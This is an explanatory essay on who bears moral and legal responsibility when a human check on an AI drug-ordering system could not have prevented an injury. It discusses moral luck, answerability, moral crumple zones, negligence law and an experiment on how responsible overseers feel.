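Suppose the pharmacist approved the order without reading it, before the laboratory had entered the kidney result. Opening the patient's record would not have prevented the harm. The pharmacist was still careless, and somebody at the hospital had chosen to rely on a check that could not catch this error. People disagree about what the pharmacist owes the patient, and about whether someone else should be held responsible instead.

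### A breach that changed nothing

The simplest view is that a pharmacist who did not cause the injury is not liable for it, just as Barnett's widow recovered nothing from the hospital that turned her husband away. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causation as necessary for liability, but not for having a duty. On this view, the pharmacist must account for the unopened record but not for the injury. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's similar view that people are to blame for a harm if they acted faultily and their action was a significant causal factor in it.

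The hospital can still discipline the pharmacist, because the rule about opening records protects every patient, and the pharmacist broke it by approving the order without opening the record. But if the injury doesn't count, the penalty should be the same as for a colleague whose unread order was sound. A hospital that disciplines people only after a patient is hurt is punishing them for the injury, whatever reason it gives. The pharmacist's representative could test for this by asking what the hospital did about earlier unread approvals that hurt nobody.

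### Two equally careless pharmacists

Suppose a second pharmacist approved an identical order unread on the same morning. For that patient, the laboratory had already entered the result, so a proper check would have prevented the injury. The two pharmacists behaved identically, and neither knew what the record contained. If we blame the second more, we do so because of when the laboratory entered the result. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

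Adams (2014) defends responsibility for bad outcomes even when nobody was at fault, after raising the fairness objection by asking whether we should be responsible only for our own efforts and actions.

The strongest case for equal blame rests on the risk each pharmacist took. Suppose one order in 100 contains this error, the error always injures the patient if nobody catches it, and a proper check has a 44% chance of preventing the injury. Each unread approval then has a 0.44% chance of leading to a preventable injury. This risk is the same for both pharmacists, and for a third whose unread order was sound. A hospital that judged people by this risk would treat 10,000 unread approvals alike, instead of singling out the 44 that led to preventable injuries.

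However, equal blame does not give both patients the same claim to compensation. Only the second patient is worse off because of a lapse, which is a good reason to compensate only that patient for it. It is probably fairest to base blame on the risk a lapse creates and compensation on the harm it causes.

The two pharmacists are equally careless only if neither knew that checking the record would be useless. If the first knew that the laboratory never enters results before noon, it may have been sensible not to open the record at nine. But the pharmacist would then also have had a reason to hold the order until noon, and failing to hold it might be a more serious lapse.

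### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues consider a different person, the one who sets an AI agent's rules before it starts work. The rules cover the agent's purposes and limits, what it should weigh, and when it must refer a decision to a human. In the pharmacy, this person might be a chief pharmacist who let the system order drugs before kidney results arrived. If the system then causes a kind of harm that the chief pharmacist's role was to guard against, they must answer for it, even if the rules were reasonable and nobody could have foreseen the injury.

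To answer, in this sense, is to give one's reasons to the people who are entitled to ask for them. The patient's right to an answer does not lapse because nobody can reconstruct how the system chose the dose. Baum and colleagues list several possible replies, which in this case might be:

- **Justification:** the rule was right, because waiting for results would have delayed urgent drugs and hurt more patients.
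- **Excuse:** the rule was wrong, but the chief pharmacist could not reasonably have known that.
- **Exemption:** guarding against this kind of harm was not part of the chief pharmacist's role.
- **Denial:** the system's order did not produce the injury.
- **Acknowledgement or apology**, if none of the others is available.

Blaming the overseer is appropriate only if their answer is inadequate. Answering for a harm also differs from strict liability in law, under which a careful defendant must still pay.

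The idea comes from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors. His *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) starts from Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, by bad luck, hits and kills a child. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the driver would wrong the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know he did.

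Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, objects that the driver has nothing to answer for, because the death reflects no judgement he should revise. Shoemaker also argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver could not have foreseen the accident. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against hitting anyone. Checking the brakes is a response to the reasons against running people over. Someone who writes an agent's rules has the same kind of opportunity each time they revise the rules.

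Whether this applies to the pharmacist depends on the pharmacist's role. Kiener requires only that a person caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Not opening the record made no difference, but approving the order did, because the drug could not have reached the patient without approval. So an approving overseer seems to owe the patient an answer. The pharmacist could honestly say, "I approved it without reading the record, and the record would not have shown the problem." That admits carelessness, so the pharmacist can still be blamed for the breach.

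A monitoring overseer who could not have stopped the order did not contribute to the injury in this way. Kiener's condition does not settle whether that overseer is answerable, because Kiener leaves open whether people can be answerable on other grounds and sets aside the difficulties about omissions. But if the hospital told the patient that someone was watching, the patient can reasonably expect that person to explain what they were doing.

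A practical objection is that too many people turn out to be answerable. Designers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to a harm, and Kiener holds that each is answerable for all of it. He accepts that questioning everyone is impractical and that choosing a few can be arbitrary, but suggests it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation, and their account covers a single person, so it doesn't apply to a hospital as an institution. A patient who needs dialysis for life may find an explanation a poor substitute for money, though the explanation may reveal a fault that supports a claim for compensation.

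### The moral crumple zone

Another view is that responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed or staffed a check that could not work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame instead, despite having had limited control over the automated system that failed. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the system.

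One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level in one tank from the level in another. Because the second tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error, although it had started with clogged filters, a recurring problem that managers had ignored.

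Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators traced the error to the software and blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the malfunction, and that investigators had worked for months before the accidents became public. This suggests that establishing early what an overseer could have seen may protect them from unfair blame.

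In most of Elish's cases, the operator's conduct made a difference. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures, and the Tempe operator would probably have saved the pedestrian by watching the road. Elish objects that blaming the operator hides the role of other people who had as much control or more, so proving that the operator was a cause does not refute her objection.

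Blaming the overseer for the harm is even harder to defend when attention would not have helped, but people may do it anyway. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even though automation had limited those humans' ability to intervene. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift of blame in medicine, where a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching the error.

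The lawyer Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform in effect requires a breach of duty. This objection is strong against requiring pharmacists to detect every wrong dose, but much weaker against requiring them to open the record.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

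### When useless oversight protects the organisation

If an organisation is liable for a lapse only when attention would have helped, it can reduce its liability by making attention less useful. Suppose one hospital gives pharmacists a minute to check each order, which is enough for a careful check to prevent 44% of injuries from this error. Another gives them ten seconds, and a careful check prevents only 4%. Pharmacists at both hospitals skip the check. A court that compensates lost chances would award 44% of full damages against the first hospital and 4% against the second. Neither would pay under the more-likely-than-not rule.

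Htin finds a similar problem in the Learned Hand formula, which US lawyers use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that no human eye can see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by looking. The burden of verifying them that way is effectively infinite, so one could argue that nobody is negligent for not doing it.

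That argument covers only one precaution. Mayrhofer (2025) explains in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* that German law requires employers to select, instruct and supervise their staff, do much the same for AI systems, and coordinate how the two work together, as far as this is possible and reasonable. She notes that when a person and an AI system judge in similar ways, making sure the person uses their own judgement does little to reduce the risk. The employer's money is then better spent on something else.

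Suppose each order carries an expected $50 of harm because kidney results arrive late. Reading the record would prevent none of this harm, but holding orders until the results arrive would prevent 80% of it, or $40 per order. If the delay costs only $15 per order, the hospital is negligent for not holding orders, even though its pharmacists could not have seen the error.

Mayrhofer also lists measures that might make human review work better, such as training, explanations of the AI's output, and advice from a second AI system. She describes an experiment by Liel and Zalmanson in which people had to find the item that matched another in length. People without advice were right about 98% of the time, but those given wrong advice by an AI followed it in about 27% of tasks. They followed it significantly less often when a second AI gave the right answer. Another measure on her list, having people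 form their own view first, did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. An employer therefore needs evidence that a measure works for the specific task.

The most direct reply to the perverse result is to locate the lapse in the decision to use the system without workable oversight. Baum and colleagues say that if nobody can genuinely oversee a system, its users should put off deploying it. The but-for test must still be applied to that decision, and the answer depends on why oversight could not work.

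| Why the check could not work | What the hospital could have done | When that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists had ten seconds per order | Allow a minute | If a careful pharmacist would have caught the dose in that time |
| The reject command was broken | Suspend the system until someone repaired it | If a doctor would have ordered a safe dose |
| The kidney result came late | Hold the order until it arrived | If the patient could safely wait |
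| The result came late and the patient could not wait | Have a doctor write the order | Probably never, because the doctor would also have lacked the result |

Applying the test to the hospital's decision instead means that the hospital no longer benefits from a useless check in the first three rows. The change does not help in the last row, but the hospital gained nothing from the useless check there, because the patient would have been harmed even without the AI system.

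The decision to deploy may also have caused the harm without being negligent. If doctors' orders harm 30 patients in every 1,000 and the system's orders harm 20, the hospital can reasonably say that it chose the safer option, even if a doctor's order would not have harmed this patient. A claim based on fault may then fail, leaving only liability without fault and the duty to answer. This defence rests on the system's safety record, so the hospital should not be able to strengthen it by pointing to a human check that it knew could not work.

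Htin would hold an organisation negligent if it used a human as a "warm body" with no real influence. After an unexplained harm, Htin would also presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. But a developer might satisfy a standard on paper and still sell a system that nobody can oversee, so a court would learn more from a measured catch rate than from a certificate. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which documented rules and regular inspections satisfy a regulator but change nothing.

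### What overseers feel responsible for

*Don't blame me* reports an experiment on how overseers judge their own responsibility for a harm they could not have prevented. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each, an alarm signalled a critical situation, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, so different groups could select from six, four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for it.

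People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. The researchers conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice, and that designers can remove bad options without losing this sense of responsibility. But the restrictions significantly improved decisions only when they left a single action, and people in that situation felt less responsible.

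In the last video, no choice could have saved the drone, so the people with several options felt more responsible but had no more power to prevent the crash. An organisation could produce the same feeling with options that do nothing, and the researchers warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so the effect may be different at work. Still, an investigator shouldn't treat a pharmacist's statement that "it was my fault" as evidence that a check would have helped.

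Taking away control does not reliably spare overseers distress either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, cites research showing that physical distance does not reliably give remote drone operators moral distance. It also warns that a constant flow of information can make operators feel more in control than they are. If an investigation finds that nobody could have caught the error, the hospital should explain this to the pharmacist as well as to the patient.
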